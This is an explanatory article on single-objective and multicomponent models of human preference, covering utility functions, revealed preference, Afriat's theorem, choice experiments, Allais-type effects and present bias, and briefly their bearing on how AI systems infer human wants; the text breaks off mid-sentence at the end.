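# Single-objective and multicomponent models of human preference

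## Preferences, choices and utility functions

A model of human preference describes, usually mathematically, how a person's wants lead to their choices. Economists have built such models for more than a century, and computer scientists now build them into software that has to work out what its users want. Most of the models are based on the idea that each person has a single fixed scale of value and chooses whatever ranks highest on it. Others are based on the observation that people often want incompatible things. For example, someone may set an alarm in the evening, then switch it off in the morning to go on sleeping. In these models, she really did want both to get up and to stay asleep, because she has several sets of preferences, and the time and circumstances determine which set governs her choice.

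### Preference, menu and utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "this person prefers X to Y". It is subjective because it belongs to someone: Ana's preference for tea over coffee is a fact about Ana rather than about the drinks. It is comparative because it involves two options, so liking tea is not by itself a preference. Ana may also be indifferent between two options, which means that she counts them as equally good. Real people sometimes cannot rank a pair of options at all, but the standard theory assumes that they always either prefer one or are indifferent.

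A menu is the set of options available in one choice. A choice function specifies what a person would take from each possible menu. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, write it as c(A), the one option the person takes from menu A. With three dishes, four menus contain more than one dish (three pairs and the full set), so the choice function is a list with four entries. With ten dishes, the list has 1,013 entries.

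A utility function is a much shorter description of the same behaviour, when one exists. It is a rule giving each option a number, so that the person prefers the option with the higher number:

A ≻ B exactly when u(A) > u(B)

where ≻ stands for "is preferred to". Ten numbers now do the work of 1,013 entries. To predict the choice from any menu, look up the numbers and take the largest.

The word "utility" is a little misleading because nineteenth-century economists used it to mean a quantity of pleasure, which they thought people chose to maximize. In the early twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure this quantity and argued that economists should rely only on the order in which people rank things. Modern theory starts with that ranking and uses numbers only to represent it.

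### Ranking and strength

Suppose that Ana prefers steak to chicken and chicken to frog's legs. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent her ranking, as do 100, 2 and 1 or any other three numbers in descending order. Economists call such numbers ordinal because only their order carries information. The gap of 98 between steak and chicken in the second set does not indicate how strongly Ana prefers steak.

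Measuring how strongly Ana prefers one thing to another takes extra data, which researchers usually get by offering gambles. A researcher can assign steak a utility of 1 and frog's legs a utility of 0, then ask Ana to choose between chicken for certain and a lottery that yields steak with probability p and frog's legs otherwise. If she is indifferent when p is 0.7, chicken has a utility of 0.7, because that is the lottery's expected utility. Expected utility is the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities, here 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0. Frank Ramsey pioneered this approach in the 1920s, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern refined it in 1944.

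Like a temperature scale, the resulting scale has an arbitrary zero and unit, but the relative sizes of differences on it are meaningful. For Ana, the step from frog's legs to chicken (0.7) is more than twice the step from chicken to steak (0.3). This comparison relies on the further assumption that Ana judges gambles by their expected utility. If someone dislikes gambling itself, whatever the prizes, the numbers will be misleading.

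### Reading wants off choices

Choices can be observed directly, unlike preferences, and in 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed to build a theory of consumer behavior on choices alone. His goal, as Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson* describes it, was to tell from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices had left the consumer better off. He wanted to start afresh, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis". In this approach, known as revealed preference, a person who chooses X when Y is also available shows that she finds X at least as good as Y. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most economists did not follow Samuelson in defining preference as choice, but they have continued to infer preferences from choices.

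Inferring preferences from choices can go wrong even when the choices are consistent. Rubinstein and Salant distinguish a person's behavioural preferences, the ranking that describes their choices, from their mental preferences, their actual attitudes to the options. In one of their examples, someone receives two candidates' files in alphabetical order and picks candidate A. An observer concludes that he thinks A is the better candidate, but he has ignored the contents of both files and likes whichever is on top of the pile. In a more extreme example, a person always picks the option that makes him least happy because of a fault in how he makes decisions. A single ranking fits all his choices, but it is the reverse of his actual preferences. A good fit therefore shows that a single ranking describes the choices, but the claim that the person wants what it ranks highest needs separate support.

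### What a single ranking requires

Not every pattern of choice has a ranking behind it. Two conditions matter most.

Transitivity is the condition that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Preferences represented by a utility function must be transitive, because if u(A) is greater than u(B) and u(B) is greater than u(C), then u(A) is greater than u(C). No utility function can represent the preferences of a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, because u(A) would have to be greater than itself. She would also have no best option when all three were available, because she would prefer one of the others to whichever she chose.

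Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that a person who chooses an option from a menu still chooses it when any of the other options are removed. In Rubinstein and Salant's notation, if A is a subset of B and c(B) belongs to A, then c(A) = c(B). The "irrelevant" alternatives are the ones the person would have turned down anyway. Choosing the highest option in a single ranking again guarantees that the condition holds, just as the tallest pupil in a school is also the tallest in her own class. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) lists contraction consistency, the Chernoff axiom and property α among the condition's other names.

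The two conditions are closely related because independence of irrelevant alternatives rules out cycles when a person picks exactly one option from every menu. Suppose she obeys independence but chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A when offered pairs. If she takes A from {A, B, C}, independence requires her to take A from {A, C}, but there she takes C. Taking B is likewise inconsistent with her choice of A from {A, B}, and taking C with her choice of B from {B, C}. When a person's choice from every menu is known, independence alone is both necessary and sufficient for one ranking to fit her choices, as Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) recall in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*.

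Transitivity is still useful because nobody ever has a complete record of a person's choices. An experimenter who offers people only pairs can detect cycles, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A, but can never detect a violation of independence, which requires comparing choices from menus of different sizes.

### The diner and the frog's legs

The standard example of such a breach comes from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, who published it in 1957. In the version that Kalai and colleagues give, a customer in a restaurant chooses chicken when the menu consists of steak and chicken. When the menu consists of steak, chicken and frog's legs, he chooses steak. (The earlier dish was originally fish, and the additions included fried snails, as Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, tell the story.)

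No single ranking of the dishes fits both of this man's choices. There are six ways to rank three dishes. His choice from the short menu rules out the three that place steak above chicken, and his choice from the long menu rules out the other three because it requires steak to be at the top. A utility function would have to make u(chicken) both greater and less than u(steak). *Choice via Dual Ownership* (Bhardwaj and LiCalzi, 2026) proves more generally that if someone takes an option from a large menu, and then takes something else from a smaller menu that still contains the first option, no single preference accounts for both choices.

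The case is awkward because the availability of frog's legs, which the customer does not order, reverses his choice between two other dishes. Switching to the frog's legs would not be puzzling, since he might simply like them best.

But he has a good reason. He likes steak if it is cooked well, and he doubts that an indifferent restaurant can do that. In his experience, only good restaurants serve frog's legs, so he takes their presence on the menu as evidence that the kitchen can cook steak.

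One response is to redescribe the options. If "steak from a good kitchen" and "steak from a doubtful kitchen" count as different options, the customer's choices fit a single ranking that puts the good steak first, the chicken second and the doubtful steak third. But a theorist with complete freedom to redescribe options could fit a single ranking to almost any behaviour. Sen (1993) gives a more fundamental response in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, arguing that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without looking at something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

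The other response keeps the dishes as they are and assumes more than one ranking. Kalai and colleagues describe the customer as applying one ranking whenever frog's legs are on the menu and another whenever they are not. This too can explain any set of choices if the theorist assumes enough rankings.

Redescription seems the better response to the diner's case. He has learned a fact about the restaurant, and it would be odd to say that his wants have changed or that a second self has made the choice. Redescription is harder to apply to the person with the alarm clock, because she already knew in the evening what a warm bed is like at six in the morning and learned nothing new when she woke.

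### One objective or several components

In a single-objective model, all of a person's choices maximise one fixed utility function, perhaps with random error. In a multicomponent model, choices come from two or more sets of preferences and a rule that combines them into one choice. Each set of preferences is a component, which some authors call a self, rationale, system or subagent. On the several-rankings reading of the diner's choices, one component ranks chicken above steak, the other ranks steak above chicken, and the rule determines which ranking applies according to whether frog's legs are on the menu. Bhardwaj and LiCalzi call this kind of rule an ownership rule, because it settles which of two preferences "owns" each menu. A single-objective model is the special case in which the same preference owns every menu.

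A single utility function can describe a person with several motives. A shopper who cares about both taste and price, and who always trades them off at the same rate, has a utility function that is the weighted sum of the two. A single ranking can also describe some people who switch between motives. Kalai and colleagues consider someone who picks the most moral option as long as it is moral enough, and who otherwise picks whatever is best for himself. A ranking that puts all the sufficiently moral options first, in order of morality, and the rest below them, in order of self-interest, produces the same choices. A multicomponent model predicts something new only when its rule for combining motives produces choices that no fixed ranking could.

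### Choice with noise

Real people are not perfectly regular, and a strict single-objective model would fail the first time someone picked the wrong sandwich by accident. Machine-learning researchers therefore usually allow for error. The most common formula, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, discuss under its usual name of Boltzmann rationality, makes better options more probable without making them certain:

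P(c) ∝ exp(β × U(c))

Here P(c) is the probability that the person takes option c, U(c) is the option's utility (its expected utility, if the outcome is uncertain), and ∝ means "is proportional to". The probability of each option is its exp(β × U) divided by the sum of exp(β × U) over every option on the menu. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If steak has utility 2 and chicken has utility 1, she chooses at random when β is 0, takes steak about 73% of the time when β is 1, and takes it more than 99% of the time when β is 5. As β grows without limit, the formula approaches strict maximisation.

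Unlike strict maximisation, the formula uses the sizes of the gaps between utilities. An observer who sees steak chosen 73% of the time infers a smaller gap than one who sees it chosen 99% of the time, if both assume the same β. This condition is needed because doubling every utility and halving β leaves all the predictions unchanged.

Random errors of this kind around one fixed utility function cannot explain a diner who reliably reverses his choice when the menu changes. Under the formula, the odds of steak against chicken are exp(β × (U(steak) − U(chicken))), which do not depend on the other dishes available. If he chooses chicken nine times in ten from the short menu, chicken must still be nine times as probable as steak on the long one.

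An AI system that learns from people observes only what they do and say, so it needs a model of how people's wants lead to behaviour to infer what they want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that inverse reinforcement learning (which infers goals from observed actions) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (which trains a system on people's judgements of its outputs) both assume that a person approximately maximises a single reward function. If that assumption is false, the system's conclusions about what the person wants may also be false.

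## When one utility function fits a person's choices

Economists have tested the assumption of a single utility function most thoroughly on purchases. Each change in prices changes which combinations of goods a shopper can afford, so even a short record of what she bought at different prices gives a good deal of information about how she ranks them. In 1967 Sydney Afriat worked out exactly when such a record fits one utility function.

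### Afriat's theorem

Suppose a shop sells fruit and chocolate. On Monday a bag of fruit costs 1 euro and a bar of chocolate costs 2 euros, and a shopper buys one bag and two bars. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she buys two bags and one bar. The table gives the cost of each bundle on each day.

| | Monday's prices | Tuesday's prices |
|---|---|---|
| Monday's bundle (1 fruit, 2 chocolate) | 5 (bought) | 4 |
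| Tuesday's bundle (2 fruit, 1 chocolate) | 4 | 5 (bought) |

Suppose a shopper buys one bundle of goods on Monday and a different one on Tuesday. On Monday she could have bought Tuesday's bundle and had a euro left for another bag of fruit. If she always prefers having more, she must strictly prefer Monday's bundle to Tuesday's. But on Tuesday she could have bought Monday's bundle and also had a euro left, so she must strictly prefer Tuesday's bundle too. No utility function can assign each bundle a higher value than the other.

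A purchase is directly revealed preferred to another bundle if the shopper could have afforded that bundle at the time. The preference is strict if the other bundle would have cost less than she spent. These preferences can form chains, such as A over B and B over C. Afriat's theorem is that a finite set of purchases fits an increasing utility function exactly when no chain containing a strict preference returns to its starting point. Economists call this condition the generalized axiom of revealed preference. It allows cycles without a strict preference because the shopper may be indifferent between the bundles in them.

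Like any cycle of preferences, a cycle with a strict step rules out a utility function, because the first bundle would need less utility than itself. The harder half of the theorem is that a function always exists when there are no such cycles. Afriat's method is to look for a utility level u and a positive number λ for each purchase, such that every pair of purchases i and j satisfies

uᵢ − uⱼ ≤ λⱼ × (cost of bundle i at prices j − cost of bundle j at prices j)

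Here λⱼ is roughly the utility of an extra euro at the time of purchase j. For the shopper, the two inequalities are u(Monday) − u(Tuesday) ≤ −λ(Tuesday) and u(Tuesday) − u(Monday) ≤ −λ(Monday). Adding them gives 0 ≤ −λ(Tuesday) − λ(Monday), which is impossible when both λs are positive. When the purchases contain no cycle with a strict step, there are always values of u and positive λs that satisfy the inequalities, and a utility function can be constructed from them.

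The word "increasing" is essential. Without it, a function that gave every bundle the same number would fit any purchases, because every bundle would be tied for best.

### Measuring a near miss

A single mistake can create a cycle, so researchers also measure how far a person's purchases are from fitting one utility function. Afriat's efficiency index, also called the critical cost efficiency index, does this by ignoring small savings. At efficiency e, a purchase counts as revealed preferred to another bundle only if that bundle cost no more than e times what the person spent. The index is the largest e at which no cycle has a strict step.

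The shopper spent 5 euros each day when the other bundle cost 4. At an efficiency of 0.9 the cut-off is 4.50, and both strict comparisons still hold. At 0.8 the cut-off is exactly 4, so neither comparison is strict and the contradiction disappears. Her index is therefore 0.8, which means some utility function fits her purchases if she may waste up to a fifth of her money. A perfectly consistent shopper has an index of 1, and many researchers follow the economist Hal Varian's suggestion and treat anything above 0.95 as close enough to consistent.

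### Budget experiments

Prices in ordinary shopping rarely vary enough for a demanding test, but experimenters can vary them as much as they like. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) did this with 1,182 adults from a panel of Dutch households. Each person divided points between a blue and a red account in 25 rounds. In one practice example, a person could choose 20 blue points and 41 red, 55.4 blue and 17.6 red, or any other combination on the line through those two. The slope of the line changed from round to round and determined how many red points a person gave up for each extra blue one. At the end, the computer randomly picked one round and one of its two accounts, and the person received 25 cents for each point in that account.

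The participants' average efficiency index was 0.881. Choi and colleagues found no violations in the choices of 22.8% of them, and another 22.4% had some violations but still scored above 0.95. By contrast, 25,000 simulated participants who chose at random averaged 0.659, and all of them violated the axiom. More than half of the real participants scored above 0.925, compared with only about 5% of the simulated ones. This is strong evidence for the single-objective model, because ordinary people facing an unfamiliar task and changing prices behaved much more like maximisers of one function than like random choosers.

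Participants whose index was one standard deviation higher also had 15 to 19% more household wealth, after adjusting for income, education and other characteristics. Choi and colleagues take this as a sign that the index measures a general ability to make good decisions.

In *Ever since Allais*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) set a harder test, with three accounts instead of two. They gave 168 students at two Californian universities 50 budgets each, which allowed many more chances for a contradiction. Only 27 students (16.1%) made choices that fitted one utility function exactly, but 63.1% scored above 0.95 and the median score was 0.968. Some students followed simple patterns. One kept the three accounts almost equal, and another put nearly everything into the cheapest. A third spent about the same amount on each account, which is what maximising the sum of the logarithms of the three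 holdings would produce. Each of these three students kept roughly to a different utility function.

Dembo and colleagues found that all 141 students who violated the axiom had, like the shopper, contradicted themselves directly at least once, choosing A when they could afford B and B when they could afford A. Intransitive preferences alone therefore can't explain their choices, because a person with a definite preference within every pair would not reverse it. Other possible explanations include slips, pairs the students could not rank, and preferences that changed during the session.

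A high index does not guarantee sensible choices. Someone who puts every point into the blue account scores a perfect 1, because a utility function that counts only blue points fits her behaviour. But each account is equally likely to pay, so whenever blue points are more expensive, she could have bought the same chances for less. Choi and colleagues checked for this by combining each participant's choices with their mirror image, in which the accounts and their prices are swapped. Anyone who cares only about the chances of winning money should find the mirrored choices just as good. The average index fell from 0.881 to 0.733 when the mirrored choices were added, so many of the rankings that fitted people's choices depended partly on the colour of the account.

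### When passing is easy

Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?*, warn that a pass may be a triumph for economic theory or may mean that almost any behaviour would have passed. How easy the test is to pass depends on how the budgets cross. If the shopper had 20 euros to spend on Tuesday instead of 5, she could buy anything she could afford on Monday, and whatever she spent the 20 euros on would have been too expensive for her on Monday. Tuesday's purchase would be revealed preferred to Monday's but never the reverse, so she would pass even if she chose at random. Household data often have this weakness, since incomes tend to grow over the years.

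*How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the choices 1,055 regular customers of a Chinese supermarket chain made in a 22-round experiment with two accounts to their monthly purchases of meat and vegetables over two years. The average consistency index was almost the same, at 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket.

These averages are similar, but the evidence behind them differs greatly in strength. *Are Consumers (Approximately) Rational?* proposes presuming that a person chooses at random until the data show otherwise. To apply this test, Chen and colleagues kept each person's budgets but shuffled which division of her money went with which budget, 10,000 times. They counted her as an approximate maximiser only if fewer than 5% of the shuffled versions had a higher index than her real choices. About 77% of people passed in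 the experiment, but only 23% did in the supermarket. An index of 0.946 in the supermarket is therefore weak evidence for a utility function. Failing the test doesn't prove that a person shops at random, either. Someone who spends about half her money on meat every month can fail because she will score close to 1 however the months are shuffled.

Supermarket data also omit most of what people buy. *Afriat in the Lab* (Heufer and van Bruggen, 2016) cites Varian's proof that no purchases can refute utility maximisation when researchers observe only some of the goods. A customer whose meat purchases seem inconsistent may have been responding to the price of restaurant meals. Chen and colleagues must assume this does not happen. Heufer and van Bruggen show that experiments avoid the problem as long as prices and spending outside the laboratory stay the same during the experiment.

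The customers who chose most consistently in the experiment were no more consistent than the others when they shopped at the supermarket. This result makes it harder to treat the index as a measure of general ability, despite the Dutch finding on wealth. In a second experiment with 302 customers, however, consistency in dividing money between risky accounts correlated at 0.41 with consistency in sharing money with a stranger and at 0.31 with consistency in buying food.

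The experiments are therefore the more convincing evidence for a single utility function, but they leave out most of what might make preferences shift. Each participant repeats one kind of decision in one format. No participant has to choose between a reward now and a larger one next month, or sees a decoy, an inferior option that makes a similar one look better.

### Many values, one function

Like taste and price, health and pleasure fit into one utility function as long as their weights stay fixed. Suppose that the shopper values fruit for her health and chocolate for pleasure, and that her utility is

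U = w × ln(fruit) + (1 − w) × ln(chocolate)

where w is the weight she puts on health. A person who maximises this function spends the share w of her money on fruit, whatever the prices. If w is always 0.5 and she has 5 euros to spend, she buys 2.5 bags and 1.25 bars on Monday, and 1.25 bags and 2.5 bars on Tuesday. Each bundle would have cost 6.25 euros on the other day, which was more than she had, so the two purchases do not conflict.

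The shopper in the table, by contrast, spent a fifth of her money on fruit on Monday and four fifths on Tuesday, as if w had risen from 0.2 to 0.8. Her choices contradict each other because the weights changed, rather than because of the number of values. More generally, Choi and colleagues point out that an additional influence on utility leaves choices consistent if it stays fixed, but can produce reversals if it varies. Present bias, the extra weight that people give to whatever happens now, is one way weights can vary.

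The test can also miss a change in weights. If w rose only from 0.5 to 0.6, the shopper would buy 1.5 bags and 2 bars on Tuesday. That bundle would have cost 5.50 euros on Monday, more than she had to spend, so she would pass Afriat's test with an index of 1. A multicomponent model with small shifts in weight can therefore fit the same purchases as a single-objective model. Only shifts that are large compared with the changes in prices lead to contradictions.

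### Gambles that break expected utility

The best-known evidence against expected utility theory, economists' standard model of choice, is a pattern that Maurice Allais described in 1953. The pattern refutes the claim that people maximize expected utility. It doesn't prove that people have no utility function, although it is sometimes taken that way.

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues give a simple example of a closely related pattern, the common-ratio effect, in *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*. A person chooses between 16 francs for certain and an 80% chance of 21 francs. She then chooses between a 25% chance of 16 francs and a 20% chance of 21 francs. The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four. Many people take the certain 16 francs in the first pair and the 20% chance of 21 francs in the second.

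No one who judges gambles by their expected utility would choose this way. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice implies that u(16) > 0.8 × u(21). Dividing by four gives 0.25 × u(16) > 0.2 × u(21), so she should take the 25% chance of 16 francs in the second pair.

Allais's own pattern, the common-consequence effect, involves removing the same chance of a prize from both options. In one version, the first choice is between 17 francs for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of 17 francs, a 15% chance of 23 and a 5% chance of nothing. Removing an 80% chance of 17 francs from each option leaves a 20% chance of 17 francs against a 15% chance of 23. Many people choose the certain 17 francs in the first pair but the chance of 23 in the second. This switch again violates expected utility theory, because the same chance of 17 francs was removed from both options.

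Both patterns violate what economists call independence, the condition that a person's preference between two gambles should not change when both are mixed with the same third gamble in the same proportions. This condition is separate from the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which concerns what a person chooses when some options are removed.

A single ranking can accommodate both patterns. For the common-ratio choices, it can put 16 francs for certain first, followed by the 80% chance of 21, the 20% chance of 21 and the 25% chance of 16. The two choices involve four different gambles, so they cannot contradict each other. A simple formula gives the same ranking. Suppose the person values each gamble at its prize multiplied by a decision weight, which equals the probability except that she treats 80% as 70%. The four gambles are then worth 16, 14.7, 4.2 and 4. Several well-known successors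 to expected utility, including rank-dependent utility and later versions of prospect theory, work similarly, dropping independence but keeping one utility function over gambles. Circular choices between gambles would be a much more serious problem, because no ranking can fit them.

Researchers also disagree about whether the common-ratio effect reflects preferences. Dividing the probabilities by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four, which makes mistakes more likely in the second pair. Under the Boltzmann formula, someone who takes the certain 16 francs 88% of the time would take the matching safer gamble in the second pair only 62% of the time. McGranaghan and colleagues argued in 2024 that such noise might explain the earlier evidence. But noise in this model only moves choices closer to an even split, so it would not make someone favour the riskier gamble.

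Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accepted the criticism of the older experiments and tried to separate preference from noise. They had 115 students in Zurich make each of 18 choices 11 times and recorded how long each choice took. People tend to decide faster when one option is clearly better for them, so the researchers inferred a preference for X over Y only if the student had chosen X at least as often as Y within every possible time limit. They could infer a preference in almost 90% of cases, and these preferences often showed the common-ratio and common-consequence effects. Noise around expected utility therefore does not adequately explain these students' choices.

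The effects seem to be real but fairly small in the budget experiments. Dembo and colleagues calculated each student's index under three requirements, each stricter than the last. The median was 0.968 when any increasing utility function was allowed. It fell to 0.898 when the function also had to rank a gamble higher if its chances were unambiguously better, and to 0.874 when it had to be an expected utility. Independence therefore accounts for only a small part of the misfit, so most successors to expected utility, which relax only independence, can improve the fit only slightly.

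### Redescribing the options

The shopper's purchases contradict each other only if fruit on Monday and fruit on Tuesday are the same good. If a theorist counts them as different goods, Monday's bundle was never on sale on Tuesday, and one utility function fits both days. The same device works for any behaviour whatsoever. Describe each option as a pair (x, A), which means "taking x from menu A", and define

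u(x, A) = 1 if x is what the person takes from A, and 0 if it is not.

A single utility function can fit any choices a person makes if the description of each choice includes enough detail. Including the date allows the function to fit choices that change over time. Including the person's whole history allows it to fit every choice, because nobody faces the same history twice.

Letting utility depend on the menu makes the function useless for prediction. An ordinary utility function assigns each option one number, whatever the menu, but u(x, A) needs a separate entry for every menu. A theorist can fill in that entry only after seeing what the person chooses, so even a thousand observed choices would not help predict the person's choice from a new menu.

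More modest redescriptions can be useful. Kalai and colleagues retell an example of Sen's as the story of a guest at a college tea party who always takes the second-largest slice of cake. Offered slices of 100, 80 and 60 grams, he takes the 80-gram slice. If someone else has already taken the largest, he takes the 60-gram slice instead of the 80-gram one. No ranking of the slices themselves fits both choices, but he may not want to look greedy. If utility is the weight of the slice minus a large penalty for taking the biggest one on the plate, a single function fits his choices at every tea party.

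This redescription adds one fact about each slice and makes a testable prediction, that the guest will take the largest slice when he is alone in the kitchen, with nobody to think him greedy. The function u(x, A) does not predict this or any other choice.

The right redescription depends on the person's reasons, which the choices alone may not reveal. Kalai and colleagues mention Daniel McFadden's observation that restaurant customers tend to order the second-cheapest wine. The customers' choices resemble the guest's, but they may believe the cheapest wine is undrinkable. If so, they should change their order if a friend tells them it is good, whereas praise for the cake would not make the guest less worried about seeming greedy.

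One ranking can fit even the choices of the person with the alarm clock if each option's description includes the hour at which she chooses. But then the theorist can't use her evening choices to predict her morning ones without also explaining why the hour matters to her.

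## Choices that reverse as time passes

When the person with the alarm clock set it in the evening, the warm bed and the benefits of getting up were both in the future. At six in the morning, she can enjoy the warm bed immediately, while most of the benefits of getting up still come later. By staying in bed, she violates time consistency, the condition that a plan made today is still preferred when the time to act comes. Economists usually explain such reversals by present bias, but people can also abandon plans because circumstances change, and researchers have found it hard to tell the two causes apart.

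### Present bias

In the standard model of choice over time, a person multiplies utility by a discount factor, δ (delta), for each day she has to wait. If δ is 0.9, ten units of utility count as 9 when they are a day away and 8.1 when they are two days away. Each extra day of waiting reduces the remaining value by a tenth, whether that day is tomorrow or next month, so a person who discounts like this never changes her mind merely because time has passed.

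Present bias adds a second number, β (beta), which reduces the value of everything that is not immediate:

U = u₀ + β × (δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is utility now, u₁ is utility one day from now, and so on. If β is 1, this is the standard model. Economists call the version with β below 1 quasi-hyperbolic discounting.

Suppose a person with a β of 0.75 and no other discounting (δ = 1) can have 6 units of utility on day 10 or 7 units on day 11. On day 0 both rewards are in the future, so she multiplies each by 0.75, values them at 4.5 and 5.25, and plans to wait for the 7. On day 10 the 6 units are immediate and count in full, but the 7 units are still worth only 5.25 to her, so she takes the 6. With a β of 0.938, the 7 units would be worth 6.57 on day 10 and she would keep to her plan. The reversal happens only if β is below 6/7, or about 0.857.

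*A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) calculated these two average values of β from 86 studies. The estimate for money was 0.938 (95% confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972) after correcting for selective reporting of results. For other rewards it was 0.750 (0.643 to 0.857), with no evidence of selective reporting. Present bias for real effort was stronger than for money but weaker than for rewards such as food.

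Money may differ from other rewards because people do not consume it when they receive it. Someone who gets 100 euros today might spend it next month, so taking the earlier payment need not mean enjoying anything earlier. The estimates also vary a lot around the averages. An earlier version of the analysis, *Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2021), included 68 estimates for money, of which 57% showed present bias, 36% showed no clear bias and 7% showed a bias towards the future. Present bias was weaker among university students than among adults in general.

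### Broken plans without present bias

A person can break a plan without being present-biased. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates three conditions that earlier studies had often conflated. They are easiest to see in three questions. A student answers the third four weeks after the first two.

| Question | Asked in | Earlier payment | Later payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Week 0 | $100 in week 0 | $105 in week 1 |
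| B | Week 0 | $100 in week 4 | $105 in week 5 |
| C | Week 4 | $100 in week 4 | $105 in week 5 |

Stationarity requires the same answer to A and B, which differ only in how far away the payments are. Time invariance requires the same answer to A and C, which offer the same delays on different dates. Time consistency requires the same answer to B and C, which offer the same payments on the same dates. A person who meets any two of these conditions also meets the third. For example, if her answer to A matches her answers to both B and C, then her answers to B and C must match.

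A present-biased student might take the $100 in A, wait for the $105 in B, and take the $100 in C. She is time invariant, but neither stationary nor time consistent. Many experiments ask only A and B and treat different answers as a sign that the person will later break her plans. This inference is valid only if the person is time invariant. Another student, who runs out of cash in week 4, might wait in A and B but take the $100 in C. She breaks her plan even though her answers in week 0 were stationary.

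Halevy asked first-year students at the University of British Columbia questions like these, varying the later payment from $99 to $110 to find the amount at which each student would wait. Of the 117 students in the main experiment, 61 answered B and C differently, and 25 of those 61 had stationary preferences. If we ignore differences of a dollar, the figure is 24 out of 47, so about half of the inconsistent students would have looked consistent in an experiment that asked only A and B. In a second experiment with 59 students, the share was lower, 12 out of 34.

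Very few students fitted the present-bias formula closely. Only 3 of the 117 were time invariant and less patient about immediate payments than about distant ones. Someone with a β of 0.938 and no other discounting would need at least $106.60 to give up an immediate $100 for a week, but would accept anything over $100 if both payments were in the future. Halevy's students needed $103.68 on average when the $100 was immediate and $104.21 when it was four weeks away. Of the 61 who changed their answers between B and C, 37 became less patient and 24 more patient, a difference that chance could explain.

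Halevy suggests that some of the changes came from a need for cash. In *Be patient when measuring hyperbolic discounting*, Janssens, Kramer and Swart (2017) report evidence consistent with this from rural Nigeria, where they had 240 people divide vouchers between earlier and later dates. They found that 43.4% violated time consistency, but only 24.2% also violated stationarity. Those who violated only time consistency had less access to informal credit and had lost more wealth during the experiment than the other participants. A single utility function can explain such behaviour, because money is worth more to people when they have less of it.

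Violating stationarity can be equally harmless. In an example from *Time consistency and stationarity*, someone likes an occasional glass of wine but not two days running. He had none yesterday, so he would like one today. He already knows he will have one in nine days, so he would rather not have another in ten. Whether he wants a glass depends on the delay, but when day 10 comes he will still want to skip it, as he planned.

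### Snacks chosen a week ahead

Food avoids some of the problems with money, since people usually eat a snack soon after they get it. Present bias can reverse a choice between two snacks even if both arrive at the same time, as long as one gives its benefits earlier. Read and van Leeuwen (1998) illustrate this in *Predicting Hunger* with a β of 0.5. Suppose that fruit gives 25 units of utility when eaten and 200 later, while chocolate gives 100 at each time. A week before eating, all the benefits are in the future, so fruit is worth 0.5 × 225 = 112.5 and chocolate 0.5 × 200 = 100, and the person plans to eat fruit. At the moment of eating, fruit is worth 25 + 0.5 × 200 = 125 and chocolate 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 150, so the person eats chocolate.

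To test this, Read and van Leeuwen offered free snacks to 200 people at their workplaces in Amsterdam. Each person chose a snack for the following week from apples, bananas, chocolate bars, crisps and coated nuts. The experimenters came either just after lunch, when most people were full, or in the late afternoon, when most were hungry, and told each person at which of these times they would return. A week later they came back and asked what the person wanted now. Many people felt they ought to take the snack they had first chosen, but the experimenters told them they could have any of the snacks.

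| Hungry when planning | Hungry when eating | Planned an unhealthy snack | Switched, among those who had planned fruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 39 of 50 | 82% |
| No | Yes | 27 of 50 | 82% |
| Yes | No | 22 of 50 | 69% |
| No | No | 13 of 50 | 62% |

Of the 200 participants, 99 planned to have fruit, but about 70 of them took an unhealthy snack when the time came. Only about 5 of the other 101 switched to fruit. If carelessness alone explained the switches, the numbers in each direction should have been much closer.

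Hunger also affected people's choices. People who expected to be hungry the following week chose unhealthy snacks more often, which is reasonable if hunger makes chocolate more appealing. But people who were hungry while planning also chose unhealthy snacks more often, even though that hunger would have passed by the time they ate. Among those who would be full when the snack arrived, 22 of the 50 who planned while hungry chose an unhealthy one, compared with 13 of the 50 who planned while full.

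### Consistent components, inconsistent whole

A multicomponent model can produce reversals like these even if every component is time consistent. Imagine a person with two components, a patient one with a discount factor of 0.9 and an impatient one with a discount factor of 0.5. Her combination rule is to average their valuations, giving each component equal weight. A reward t days away then has a weight of

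½ × 0.9ᵗ + ½ × 0.5ᵗ

which is 0.70 at a delay of one day, 0.53 at two days and 0.427 at three. Waiting from today until tomorrow costs 30% of a reward's value, but waiting from day 2 until day 3 costs only 19%. She becomes more patient as the rewards move further away.

Suppose she can have 10 units on day 2 or 13 on day 3. On day 0 they are worth 5.3 and 5.55 to her, so she plans to wait. On day 2 the 10 units are immediate and the 13 are worth only 0.70 × 13 = 9.1, so she takes the 10. On both days, the patient component gives the 13 units a higher value and the impatient component gives the 10 a higher value. On day 0 both rewards are so far away that the impatient component gives little value to either, so the patient component determines her choice. When the 10 units are immediate, the impatient component's values differ by much more, and this difference outweighs the patient component's.

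The present-bias formula is itself an average of this kind. It can be rewritten as

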